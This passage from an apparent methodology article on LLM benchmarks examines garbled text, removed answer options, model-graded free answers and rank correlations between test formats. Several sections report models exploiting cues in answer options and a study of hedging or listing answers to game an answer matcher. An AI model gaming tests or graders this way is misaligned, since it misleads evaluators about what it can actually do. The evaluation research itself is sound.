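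Twelve models took the test, the newest from early 2025. On clean text, many of their scores were too close to tell apart, but at p = 0.3 most were distinguishable. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, matched much larger models on clean text but scored like the small ones as the damage increased. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were clearly the best from p = 0.3 onwards. Two other reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than non-reasoning models. Bradley found the test most informative with p between 0.3 and 0.4.

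At p = 0.6, nearly every model scored well below the one-third expected from random guessing among three options. This happened because the test included only questions that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had guessed wrong without the passage, and when the passage was almost unreadable, models guessed as they would have without it. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were affected most. An evaluator who uses this filter should leave the models used to select the questions out of the comparison.

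### Damaged text and newer models

Later studies damage the text in other ways, and the results depend heavily on the kind of damage. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typing error in each of 10% of the words in 400 questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. The 5.7-point difference between the two damaged scores is about two standard errors, so it is only moderate evidence that reasoning lowers scores on damaged text. Still, it suggests that the advantage of Bradley's two best reasoning models may not carry over to other kinds of damage.

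Restoring the original pieces of text returned four smaller models to their scores on clean text, so the errors had damaged the input but not the models' ability to reason about it. Some damage is impossible to undo, however, because the altered text looks normal, as when swapped digits turn 48 into 84. The smaller models failed maths problems they had solved in clean form 77% of the time when the swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. The answer key still assumes the original number, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly gets no credit.

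In *LANTERN*, even heavy damage to the text had a limited effect on scores for MMLU itself. When up to half of the words in each question contained errors, the most affected model's score fell by 10.6%. Scores on GPQA showed no clear trend. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

More damage does not always make a test harder. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, inserted spaces inside words at 11 rates, from no spaces to one between every pair of adjacent letters. Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had to find lines missing from a document. Their scores were lowest at moderate rates and partly recovered when every letter stood alone. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored near the maximum at every rate, so inserting spaces would not have made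 that saturated test useful again for these two models.

### Which control is more useful

LogiHard adds a task that people can still do, and the questions it produces have a definite right answer at every level. Garbling adds the task of reading damaged text, and people are good at some forms of this. *Word Form Matters* (2025) notes that they can read words with scrambled middle letters if the first and last letters stay in place. But Bradley gives no human scores for passages with a third of their characters replaced, so the highest achievable score at each value of p is unknown.

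Garbling is also awkward to apply to MMLU, where most questions have no separate passage. Bradley suggests garbling the whole question and leaving the options clean. In the question about the list from 25 to 100, damage might turn 100 into "#00". A clever reader could recover the missing digit from the options, since a list ending at 200 would contain 176 numbers and 176 is not among them. If the damage removes the word "not" from a legal question, the options may not help the reader recover it.

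Training would probably remove much of LogiHard's effect. A program can produce unlimited practice items with correct answer keys, and Liu and colleagues recommend such items as training data. Once a model has picked the right original statement, the remaining steps are mechanical, and an agent could do them with a few lines of code. The researchers did not test the effect of either training or code.

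Practice helps models with damaged text only if the original information can still be recovered. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every visible one, which changes nothing for a human reader. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 94.1% to 43.4%, but a single worked example in the prompt raised it to 78.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text also made models more robust in *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of event detection in Bangla. But neither examples nor training can restore a digit that has left no trace, so the accuracy loss that remains after training comes partly from questions nobody could answer, and that part is not real room for improvement.

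## Removing the options and grading free answers

A laboratory can also delete the answer options and have the model write its own answer. This lowers scores too, and it is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely give a model four possible answers when they ask it a question. MMLU's creators chose multiple choice in 2020 because they had no good way to grade free answers, but newer language models can do most of that grading.

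### What the options give away

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options have a unit, such as 2.3 J/K or −4.8 J/K. The tenth, the correct answer, is 0 with no unit. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, use the question as an example of a shortcut, since someone who knows no physics might pick 0 because it looks different. The options also help people who know some physics. The entropy of the gas rises by about 2.9 J/K, but that is not an option, which hints that "total" includes the surroundings, whose entropy falls by the same amount.

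To measure how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on options and answer keys without any questions. They then tested it on items it had not seen:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (an expansion of GPQA made with the help of models) | 10% | 34% |
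| MMMU-Pro (questions with pictures) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

After the usual correction for luck, the model could identify the answer from the options alone for about 19% of MMLU questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro questions. The extra options in MMLU-Pro made blind guessing harder but made it easier to guess from clues in the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect the cause is the distractors that GPT-4-Turbo wrote, which may differ in style from the correct answers that people wrote.

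An obvious repair is to delete the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of four options eight times in random order, without the question, and Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

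Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku and subtracted the effect of each model's preference for certain answer positions. Four models still scored 8 to 27 points above chance, and the other 14 scored within about 3 points of it. A test cleaned by one model can therefore still contain clues that a stronger model can use.

Some of this success probably reflects legal knowledge. The options in this exam are complete legal statements. In one question, a wrong option allows children under 14 to carry out "various" everyday transactions, while the correct option, like the law, allows "minor" ones. Someone who knows the civil code could spot the error without seeing the question. On another law exam, whose options only refer to numbered items, such as "i and iii", models scored no better than chance without the questions.

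### Whether models use these cues in a normal test

The 39% and 41% scores measure what a model can learn from thousands of answer keys, not how models normally answer. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone. A model that can choose an answer without seeing the question may still rely on the question when it is provided.

*Artifacts or Abduction*, an early study of prompts that contain only the options, had raised this worry in 2024. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested it directly in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* They looked for pairs of common-sense questions in which each question's correct answer was also a distractor for the other. They gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", so that each option was correct once. A model that ignores the question can do no better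 than chance on such pairs.

Twelve models ranked almost the same on these 820 questions as on the original tests, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 for two prompt lengths. None of them seems to have earned its rank mainly through cues in the options. But a weakness that all twelve shared equally would not have changed the ranking. The models were also all open models from 2024 or earlier that did not reason at length.

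Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied newer models, including GPT-5, which scored 55.7% on the school science test ARC without seeing the questions. They read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models. Sometimes a model used a superficial cue, such as which number looked messiest. More often it recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

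A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer, so these proportions are only suggestive. But they make it hard to treat every correct answer given without seeing the question as cheating, since students with partial knowledge use the same methods in exams. Still, a model that can reconstruct the question and pick the best option has not shown that it could have produced the answer itself.

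### How answer matching works

In answer matching, a second model compares a free-form answer with the reference answer, which is normally the text of the old correct option. Chandak and colleagues applied it to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in three steps:

1. **Filter the questions.** "Which of these statements is true?" has no answer without the statements. DeepSeek-V3 rated how well each MMLU-Pro question could stand alone, on a scale from 1 to 10, and about 5,500 of the 12,000 scored at least 8. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and two people checked whether each was specific enough and had only one correct answer. Both approved 493. The same human check left 126 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.
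2. **Collect a free answer.** The tested model gets the question without the options. It can reason first, but it has to mark its final answer clearly, and only that part counts.
3. **Compare it with the reference.** The second model, called the matcher, gets the question, the reference answer and the final answer, and replies 1 for a match or 0 for no match. The answer must include everything in the reference but can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog" but "dog" doesn't match "Labrador". Numbers must agree to within 1%.

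The matcher only checks whether a response agrees with the answer key, so it can grade questions that it could not answer itself. Any mistake in the key carries over into the grades.

Filtering removes the most questions. If the human check had approved the same share of all 5,500 questions, a little over a quarter of MMLU-Pro would remain. The remaining questions are weighted heavily towards science and mathematics, where answers are often single numbers, while law, history and psychology make up a smaller share than before. Converting MMLU this way would produce a harder test of a narrower set of subjects.

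Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) dropped every question with certain phrases, including "which of the following". Their example of a question that needs its options is about the location of the pituitary gland, but anyone who knows the answer could give it without options if the question were "Which body cavity contains the pituitary gland?" Rewording would save many such questions, although someone would have to check that each still has only one answer.

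### Agreement with human graders

Simple percentage agreement can make a bad grader look good. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with a careful human 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement two graders would reach by chance if they accepted answers at the same average rate. A π of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a π of 1 means agreement is perfect.

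They first used competition maths problems, for which a program can check free answers exactly. For one small model's answers, the methods agreed with the program as follows:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters compares it with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
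| The tested model judges each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze (the most probable option text) | 0.07 |

About half of the free answers were correct, so a π of 0.97 means that the tiny matcher agreed with the program on roughly 98 or 99 answers out of 100. DeepSeek-V3 was much less accurate without the reference, because it had to work out the solution itself.

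The low π of 0.26 for multiple choice means that solving a problem with options was a poor guide to whether the model could solve it without them, not that the answers were misgraded. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only with the options.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can check the answers, two of the researchers graded nearly 800 responses per benchmark by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. This is good evidence that recent models can recognise paraphrases, but it doesn't test whether the answer keys are correct, because the human graders also assumed the reference answers were right.

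### Lower scores, different rankings and similar costs

On the 126 suitable GPQA Diamond questions, models from 2025 or earlier scored more than 20% lower without options, and the best reached only 60%. Part of this drop occurs because models can no longer gain points by guessing among the options. A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 70%, so guessing could account for about half of a 20-point drop. Models that now score above 96% with options would presumably also do much better without them, so there is probably less headroom now.

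The rankings of the 17 models also changed. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they wrote their own answers. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose were optimised for conversation. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but the GPQA Diamond comparison used only 126 questions, which gives a score near 60% a standard error of more than four points. Small changes in rank on that test are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models.

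Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in this study, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Models wrote longer responses when given options. They often solved the problem first, found that their answer was not on the list, and started again or checked each option. The matcher added little to the cost of generating the answers. But the saving depends on models reasoning in writing. Multiple choice is much cheaper for testing a base model that only has to rate four letters.

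### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tried to find out when options help. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and presented the questions in five ways:

- The options without the question
- The question and options together, with reasoning before the choice
- The question alone, with a free answer
- The question alone, with reasoning, followed by the options and an immediate choice of letter
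- Versions in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options

All the models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they had to give a free answer. To separate this help from luck, Raman and colleagues compared the multiple-choice accuracy A_MC with the score that a model would get by combining its free-text accuracy A_FT with blind guesses among k options. Their measure of exploitation amounts to

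E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT) / k]

OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly in free text. If it guessed blindly among four options on the rest, it would score 83%. If it scored 90% with options, E would be the difference, 7 points.

The gap of 30 to 40 points is probably too large, because Raman and colleagues graded free answers with code instead of a matcher. The code checks whether two numbers are equal or two formulas equivalent, and they left out questions whose reference answers it could not handle. But it cannot reliably recognise when two different phrases mean the same thing, so a model could score zero for a correct answer worded differently, even though it would have chosen the right letter on the multiple-choice version.

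Their comparison of the order of reasoning is more convincing, because they counted a question as correct if the model either wrote the right answer or chose the right letter afterwards. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance when models did all their reasoning before the options appeared. When models could reason with the options in view, all but one scored higher than their earlier reasoning would explain, even after a correction for what the options alone revealed.

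The cleanest version of this test requires a model to choose a letter without further reasoning. Most reasoning models can't do that, so Raman and colleagues used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning they could switch off for the last step. The result therefore doesn't show how large the effect is for a model like o3.

A model can calculate a wrong answer and still get the question right by picking the closest option. This accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also reports this behavior. Three leading models answered calculation questions either by choosing an option or by writing a program that computed the answer. After corrections for guessing and defective answer keys, they scored 12 to 27 points higher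 with options. In the clearest cases, a model noted that its result was not on the list and chose the nearest value. But writing a program is an extra task, so the options may not explain the whole gap.

### News questions and medical cases

Two 2026 studies gave commercial chatbots the same questions with and without answer options, and their results were very different. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots with web search about details in that day's BBC articles, such as a figure or a place. On 850 pairs of answers from a single day, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. Lucky guesses could account for about 6 points of the 16-point gap.

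Every chatbot lost between 11 and 22 points, and their order stayed the same with all three graders. This suggests that removing the options made the questions harder without changing much about what they measured. But the chatbots were easy to rank, since their multiple-choice scores in the main study ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%. The result is therefore weak evidence about models a point apart, which are the ones a saturated test has to separate.

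Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on difficult medical cases, most of them with X-rays or other images. Six of the cases appeared in both multiple-choice and free-answer formats, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in only one format, ten times with free answers and six times with multiple choice.

More than half of the ten came from one case about the cervical spine, which all seven systems passed in free form but only one passed with options. Across the other five cases, the systems passed seven times with options and five times without, so the study does not clearly show which format is harder.

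The 16 changes are also weaker evidence of a format effect than Sharma and colleagues suggest. They point out that the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts excludes zero, but some verdicts would change even if a system answered twice in the same format. They saw systems give different answers to the same case on different dates, yet their comparison used only one answer from each system to each version. The grading standards also differed between formats. A multiple-choice answer passed only if its reasoning was also sound, while a free answer passed if the plan as a whole would be acceptable care.

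Their notes offer a plausible explanation for changes in both directions. A system that writes freely can pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, and it loses that advantage when it has to choose one. In other cases, the options point it towards an injury it would have missed. A system can't hedge much on news questions about a single figure, so its results are more likely to match across the two formats. Most questions that pass the filter for answer matching resemble the news questions more than the treatment plans.

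### Grading errors, vague answers and questions with several answers

A matcher's mistakes matter less in the middle of the scale than near the top. Suppose it rejects 3% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 59.4%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A model that is right 98% of the time would score only 95.1%. In the news study, the three graders disagreed on 45 of 850 answers, yet the overall scores they gave differed by less than a point. Near the top of a free-answer test, wrong rejections limit the score a model can reach, just as faulty answer keys do.

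The choice of matcher can also affect scores. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings did not change significantly between three recent matchers, and they saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers. But Khatore and colleagues found that one small model, Gemma 2 2B, gave far higher scores than the others and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. A laboratory should check its matcher against a sample of human grades and then use the same version for every model it compares.

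A model might also gain credit by writing something vague or listing several answers in case one matches. Chandak and colleagues' matching instructions allow extra correct answers but don't mention extra wrong ones. Khatore and colleagues tested this by telling two models to hedge when unsure, to write at length, or to combine a right answer with a contradictory one. These tactics generally lowered scores. With yes-or-no grading, hedging turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on at most 9% of GPQA Diamond questions. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of the questions.

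This result is reassuring about crude tricks, but the experiment probably overstates how well matchers resist them. The hedging prompt told the models they did not need to be accurate, so some of the lower scores may reflect worse answers. Khatore and colleagues also used fixed prompts, whereas a developer who trained a model against a matcher could find much better tactics. Requiring one short final answer and rejecting any response that offers alternatives would remove the easiest tactics.

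Questions with several valid answers are harder to fix. If the reference lists only one of them, even a perfect matcher will reject the others. The test's makers can list every distinct answer or drop the question, but a complete list is unrealistic for many questions in law or history. This is a bigger problem for MMLU than grading errors, since about a fifth of its questions ask for the best of several options, and many of those have no single best answer once the options are removed.

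Strict text matching can be enough when answers are short. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about videos of online tutoring, graded answers with a program that agreed with human graders on 48 of 50. Removing the options lowered two models' accuracy by about 12 points, and both remained better at the same type of question.

Akhtar and colleagues found open-ended benchmarks about as saturated as closed ones, so requiring free answers may not keep a test hard for long. Dropping the options immediately removes the hints they give and the chance of a lucky guess, but models can still learn the answers.

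## Testing whether the reformatted test measures the same ability

A model may score lower on a reformatted test because the test requires more of the intended ability, or because the new format adds an unrelated difficulty. A comparison by Ivanov and Volkov seems to favour the first explanation. They compared MMLU-Pro with tinyRe-MMLU, their small version of MMLU with paired ten-option questions, and found that the larger models' scores on the two tests differed by less than 5 points on average. MMLU-Pro needed expert reviewers, while a program produced tinyRe-MMLU cheaply. If both tests measure the same ability, a laboratory could skip the expert work.

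### What the matching scores could mean

The match surprised Ivanov and Volkov, who suggested two possible causes. The effort of decoding two questions at once might replace the reasoning that MMLU-Pro requires. Or both tests might push models to the limit of their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's internal representation of a prompt can vary. Only the second explanation involves a shared limit. Under the first, the tests are hard for different reasons that happen to lower scores by the same number of points.

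Such a coincidence is plausible because Re-MMLU's difficulty depends on arbitrary choices. Putting three questions in each prompt would presumably have lowered the scores, and giving four options per question would have raised them. Some combination of these choices would probably match MMLU-Pro's average score, whatever ability the format measured. However, Ivanov and Volkov don't seem to have tuned their test this way, and matching the scores of several models is harder than matching one average. Still, only the larger models' scores match. The smaller ones scored below 10% on tinyRe-MMLU, while models as small as Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B scored between 27% and 35% on MMLU-Pro.

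Ivanov and Volkov do not make clear whether tinyRe-MMLU scores count individual questions or pairs. If a model gets credit only when it answers both questions in a pair correctly, a model that scores 70% is probably answering about 84% of the individual questions correctly. The same percentage on the two tests would then mean quite different shares of questions answered correctly.

The test is also small. With about 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Even if every model's true scores on the two tests were identical, this noise would make them differ by about 3.7 points on average. If every model had a true gap of three or four points, the average measured difference would still be below 5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly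 and another answers 52. The second model is not reliably better, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, because another 100 questions could easily have favoured the first model.

### The same score on different questions

A larger test would reduce the noise, but equal averages would still settle little. Suppose a laboratory gives a model the same 100 questions in two formats and it answers 70 correctly in each. The number it answers correctly in both can be anything from 40 to 70:

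| | Right in both | Right only in format A | Right only in format B | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 |
| Smallest overlap | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, the expected overlap would be 70% of 70, or 49. The two scores are the same in all three rows, but the formats produce the same result on every question in the first row and on only 40 in the last.

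Nobody can draw up this table for tinyRe-MMLU and MMLU-Pro, because their questions are mostly different. Many of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU, so a few dozen may appear in both tests, but that is too few for a useful comparison. The evidence has to come from patterns across many models. If the two tests measure the same ability, a model that does unusually well on one for its size and age should also do unusually well on the other.

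Two versions of a test can produce similar average scores but rank models differently. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had a language model turn maths problems into small programs that draw new names and numbers and compute the new answers. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 16 models averaged 94.9% on the originals and 95.2% on the new versions, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.71. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, the average fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, but the rank correlation was higher, at 0.81. The lower correlation on GSM8K is probably due to saturation, because small amounts of noise can reorder models that all score near the ceiling.

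### What a rank correlation leaves out

A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For n models without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of GPQA questions, the correlation between ordinary and pooled scores was 0.94 across eleven models. These are the five that scored highest on the ordinary questions:

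| Model | Ordinary GPQA | Pooled GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 56.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.7% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.2% | 45.3% |

Among these five models the correlation is 0.8, and it falls to 0.6 without Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leads by 23 points. Scores in the full set range from 31% to 89%, and almost any test of general ability would rank a model at 89% above one at 31%. Such easy comparisons account for most of the full set's 0.94 correlation, but a laboratory with a saturated test needs help comparing models of similar ability.

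The drop to 0.8 is also weak evidence of a change in what the test measures. Two pairs of models swapped places under pooling, but they were only 0.7 and 1.5 points apart on the ordinary questions. Wang found that the standard error of the gap between two models is usually close to that of a single model's score, which is about 2.3 points here with 415 questions. Both pairs were statistically tied, so the ordinary test had not established which model in each pair was better.

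In each swapped pair, a Gemini model overtook one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Pooling the options lowered the two gpt-oss models' scores by about 15 points each and the two Gemini models' scores by 8 to 9. After pooling, the Gemini models led by 5.8 and 4.6 points, or roughly two standard errors each. Pooling may therefore have revealed a real difference, but that difference could be in how the two model families handle a long merged list rather than in what they know about science.

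Small samples of models make such correlations even less certain. If a test ranked five models at random, its rank correlation with another test would still be 0.8 or higher about 7% of the time. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats a recommendation by Perlitz and others to compare benchmarks on at least ten models. Even with the fifteen models in that paper, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero.

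Tests of different abilities can also rank models alike. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compared IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, with EQ-Bench, which tests their understanding of emotions. The two tests put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.80. A high correlation across a wide range of models may therefore show only that good models tend to be good at most things.

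A low correlation can also mislead. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test models on scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The same ten models ranked very differently on the two benchmarks, with a tau of 0.29 for severity scoring and 0.24 for attacker identification. The benchmarks used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may explain the disagreement even if both measure the same abilities.

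But some formats produce unrelated results. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models described their own traits in two formats, by rating direct statements and by responding to scenarios. The two formats' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of −0.07 across models. Noise in the direct ratings is an unlikely cause, because two ways of scoring them agreed almost perfectly for the seven models that allowed the comparison. Knowledge tests usually agree far better across formats than these personality questionnaires did, but the result shows that two formats can measure different things even when they were designed to measure the same one.

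### Multiple choice and written answers in human exams

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades by comparing multiple-choice exams with written ones. Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, list three possible outcomes of a change in format:

- Average scores and the order of the test-takers both stay the same.
- The averages change but the order doesn't, which suggests that both formats measure the same ability.
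- The averages and the order both change, which suggests that the formats measure different abilities.

They found the middle outcome for factual knowledge. In their first study, 142 people answered 72 questions online on subjects from physics to art, some with four options and some without. They estimated that a typical participant had about a 55% chance of answering a typical question correctly with options and a 21% chance without. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gap, since someone who knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 55% with four options.

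Their second study used different questions in each format, as in the comparison of tinyRe-MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but the same 300 people answered all of them, so it could still test for a shared ability. After a statistical correction for noise, the correlation between the formats was close to 1. A statistical model with a separate ability for each format explained the results no better than one with a single general ability. A model with separate abilities for the natural sciences, social sciences, humanities and life sciences explained them significantly better than the single-ability model. People differed in which subjects they knew, but hardly at all in how well they handled a particular format.

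Goecke and colleagues warn that this may not hold for reasoning tests. It may not hold for language models either. Most adults have years of practice with both kinds of question, but a model's developers may have trained it heavily on one kind and hardly at all on the other.

A broader review, *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023), found weaker agreement between exams with and without answer options. Across 102 studies, the average correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.67, and scores were 0.65 standard deviations higher with options. Multiple-choice scores had a correlation of about 0.80 with short written answers and about 0.46 with essays, probably because essays also test writing and organisation.

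The 0.67 is not corrected for noise, so it understates the true agreement. If both exams had a reliability of 0.8, meaning that scores on each would correlate at 0.8 with scores on a repeat, two exams of exactly the same ability would correlate at 0.8. An observed 0.67 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.84. The essays and other long answers in the older studies could explain much of the remaining gap between this review and Goecke's near-perfect agreement.

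Breuer and colleagues also checked whether formats with similar average scores showed closer agreement about who did well. Across 39 results with both figures, they found almost no relationship between the size of the score gap and the strength of the agreement (correlation −0.03). For human exams, then, the kind of similarity in average scores that Ivanov and Volkov found is practically no guide to whether two formats measure the same ability.

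### Checks for a reformatted test

If the old and new versions contain the same questions, the easiest first step is to compare a model's answers to each question in both formats. Some disagreement is normal, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. Wang calls this prediction noise and found that, in comparisons between two models, it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. A laboratory therefore has to run each format at least twice to measure it.

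Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 10, and has an even chance on the other 40. It averages 70, but two runs in the same format share only about 60 correct answers. An overlap of 60 between two formats would therefore be perfect agreement, even though it looks far from the maximum of 70. In general, if a and b are the shares of correct answers in formats A and B, X is the share correct in both, and R_A and R_B are the shares correct in both of two runs of the same format, the agreement corrected for noise is

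r = (X − ab) / √((R_A − a²) × (R_B − b²))

In the example, an overlap of 58 between the formats gives r = 0.82, and an overlap of 52 gives 0.27. A value near 1 means the same questions are easy or hard for the model in both formats, while a value near 0 means the new format has changed which questions it can answer, even if the two scores are equal.

A high r can also arise because some questions are easy for every model. To check for this, the laboratory should calculate the overlap between one model's answers in the old format and a different, equally good model's answers in the new one. If that overlap is as large as a single model's overlap across the two formats, the agreement comes from how difficult the questions are rather than what each model knows.

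*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test about long audio recordings, shows how much the two formats can overlap in practice. Models answered each question both with options and in their own words. Excluding written answers that earned partial credit, the two formats led to the same verdict 59% of the time, compared with 48% expected by chance. Cases where a model was right only with options outnumbered the reverse by three to one. In one example of the reverse, all five models shown could state the right answer, but four of them chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options. How much of the disagreement is noise depends on how often these models would contradict themselves in a single format.

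**Close competitors.** The next check is whether models that score within a few points of each other in the old format keep their order in the new one. Some near ties will reverse even if only the selection of questions changes. Zheng and Yang (2026) showed this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using existing results on five benchmarks. They looked for questions on which some families of models, such as Qwen or Llama, did better or worse than their general ability predicted. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the smallest family effects, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same.

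The overall rankings barely changed, with a tau of at least 0.90 on every benchmark. But on MMLU-Pro, 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other changed places, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only 18.5% changed places between random halves of the test. On MMLU the figures were 41% and 16%. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

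A laboratory can use random halves of its old test as a baseline in the same way. If reformatting reverses the order of nearly tied models no more often than using a random half does, the new format probably still measures the same ability. If it reverses many more, the new format has introduced something that affects some models more than others, which could be a deeper test of the subject or a skill specific to the format.

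To find out whether the reformatted test's added difficulty reflects the ability being tested, the laboratory needs a separate measure of that ability. For a biology test, that could be how well models answer biologists' questions in their own words. If the reformatted scores predict this result better than the old ones among models of similar ability, the format has added useful information. If they predict it worse, the new difficulty comes mostly from noise or an unrelated skill. The separate measure should not share the new format's peculiarities, since a task that also requires several answers at once could agree with Re-MMLU for that reason alone.

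Harder formats don't always do better on this check. Breuer and colleagues found that school performance had a correlation of 0.38 with multiple-choice scores but only 0.27 with scores on exams without options. School grades may depend partly on multiple-choice exams, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the format with lower scores is more meaningful.

If people who know the subject score as well in the new format as in the old one, the questions are still answerable and the answer key is probably sound. If they lose as much as the models, the format has made the questions harder for everyone or broken some of them, and the highest achievable score has fallen. But steady human scores are not enough to show that the models' losses reflect gaps in their knowledge of the subject. On LogiHard, for example, volunteers lost only a few points, while the models usually judged the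 original statements correctly but failed when they had to combine them.

Another option is to keep the format but remove the intended difficulty. If scores recover, the format alone did not cause the loss. Eltahir and colleagues did this for pooling with their unrelated options, and scores recovered. Re-MMLU has no such control, but one would be easy to build by pairing each MMLU question with a trivial one, such as 2 + 2, and keeping ten options for both and the same two-digit reply. If a model lost as much on these pairs as on the real ones, the cause would be the reply format and the longer prompt rather than the need to recall two facts.

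Cheng and colleagues used whole benchmarks as controls. They suspected that scores on the 2024 AIME problems fell after rewriting because models had been trained on the originals. To check whether the rewriting itself had made problems harder, they also tested rewritten problems from Beyond-AIME, which is at least as difficult but has circulated much less. The average score there went from 58.3% to 57.3%, a change well within the noise. Scores on the 2025 AIME problems, which had been public for less time, fell half as much as scores on the 2024 problems. Together these results make prior exposure the most likely cause, although only the developers could confirm it from their training data.

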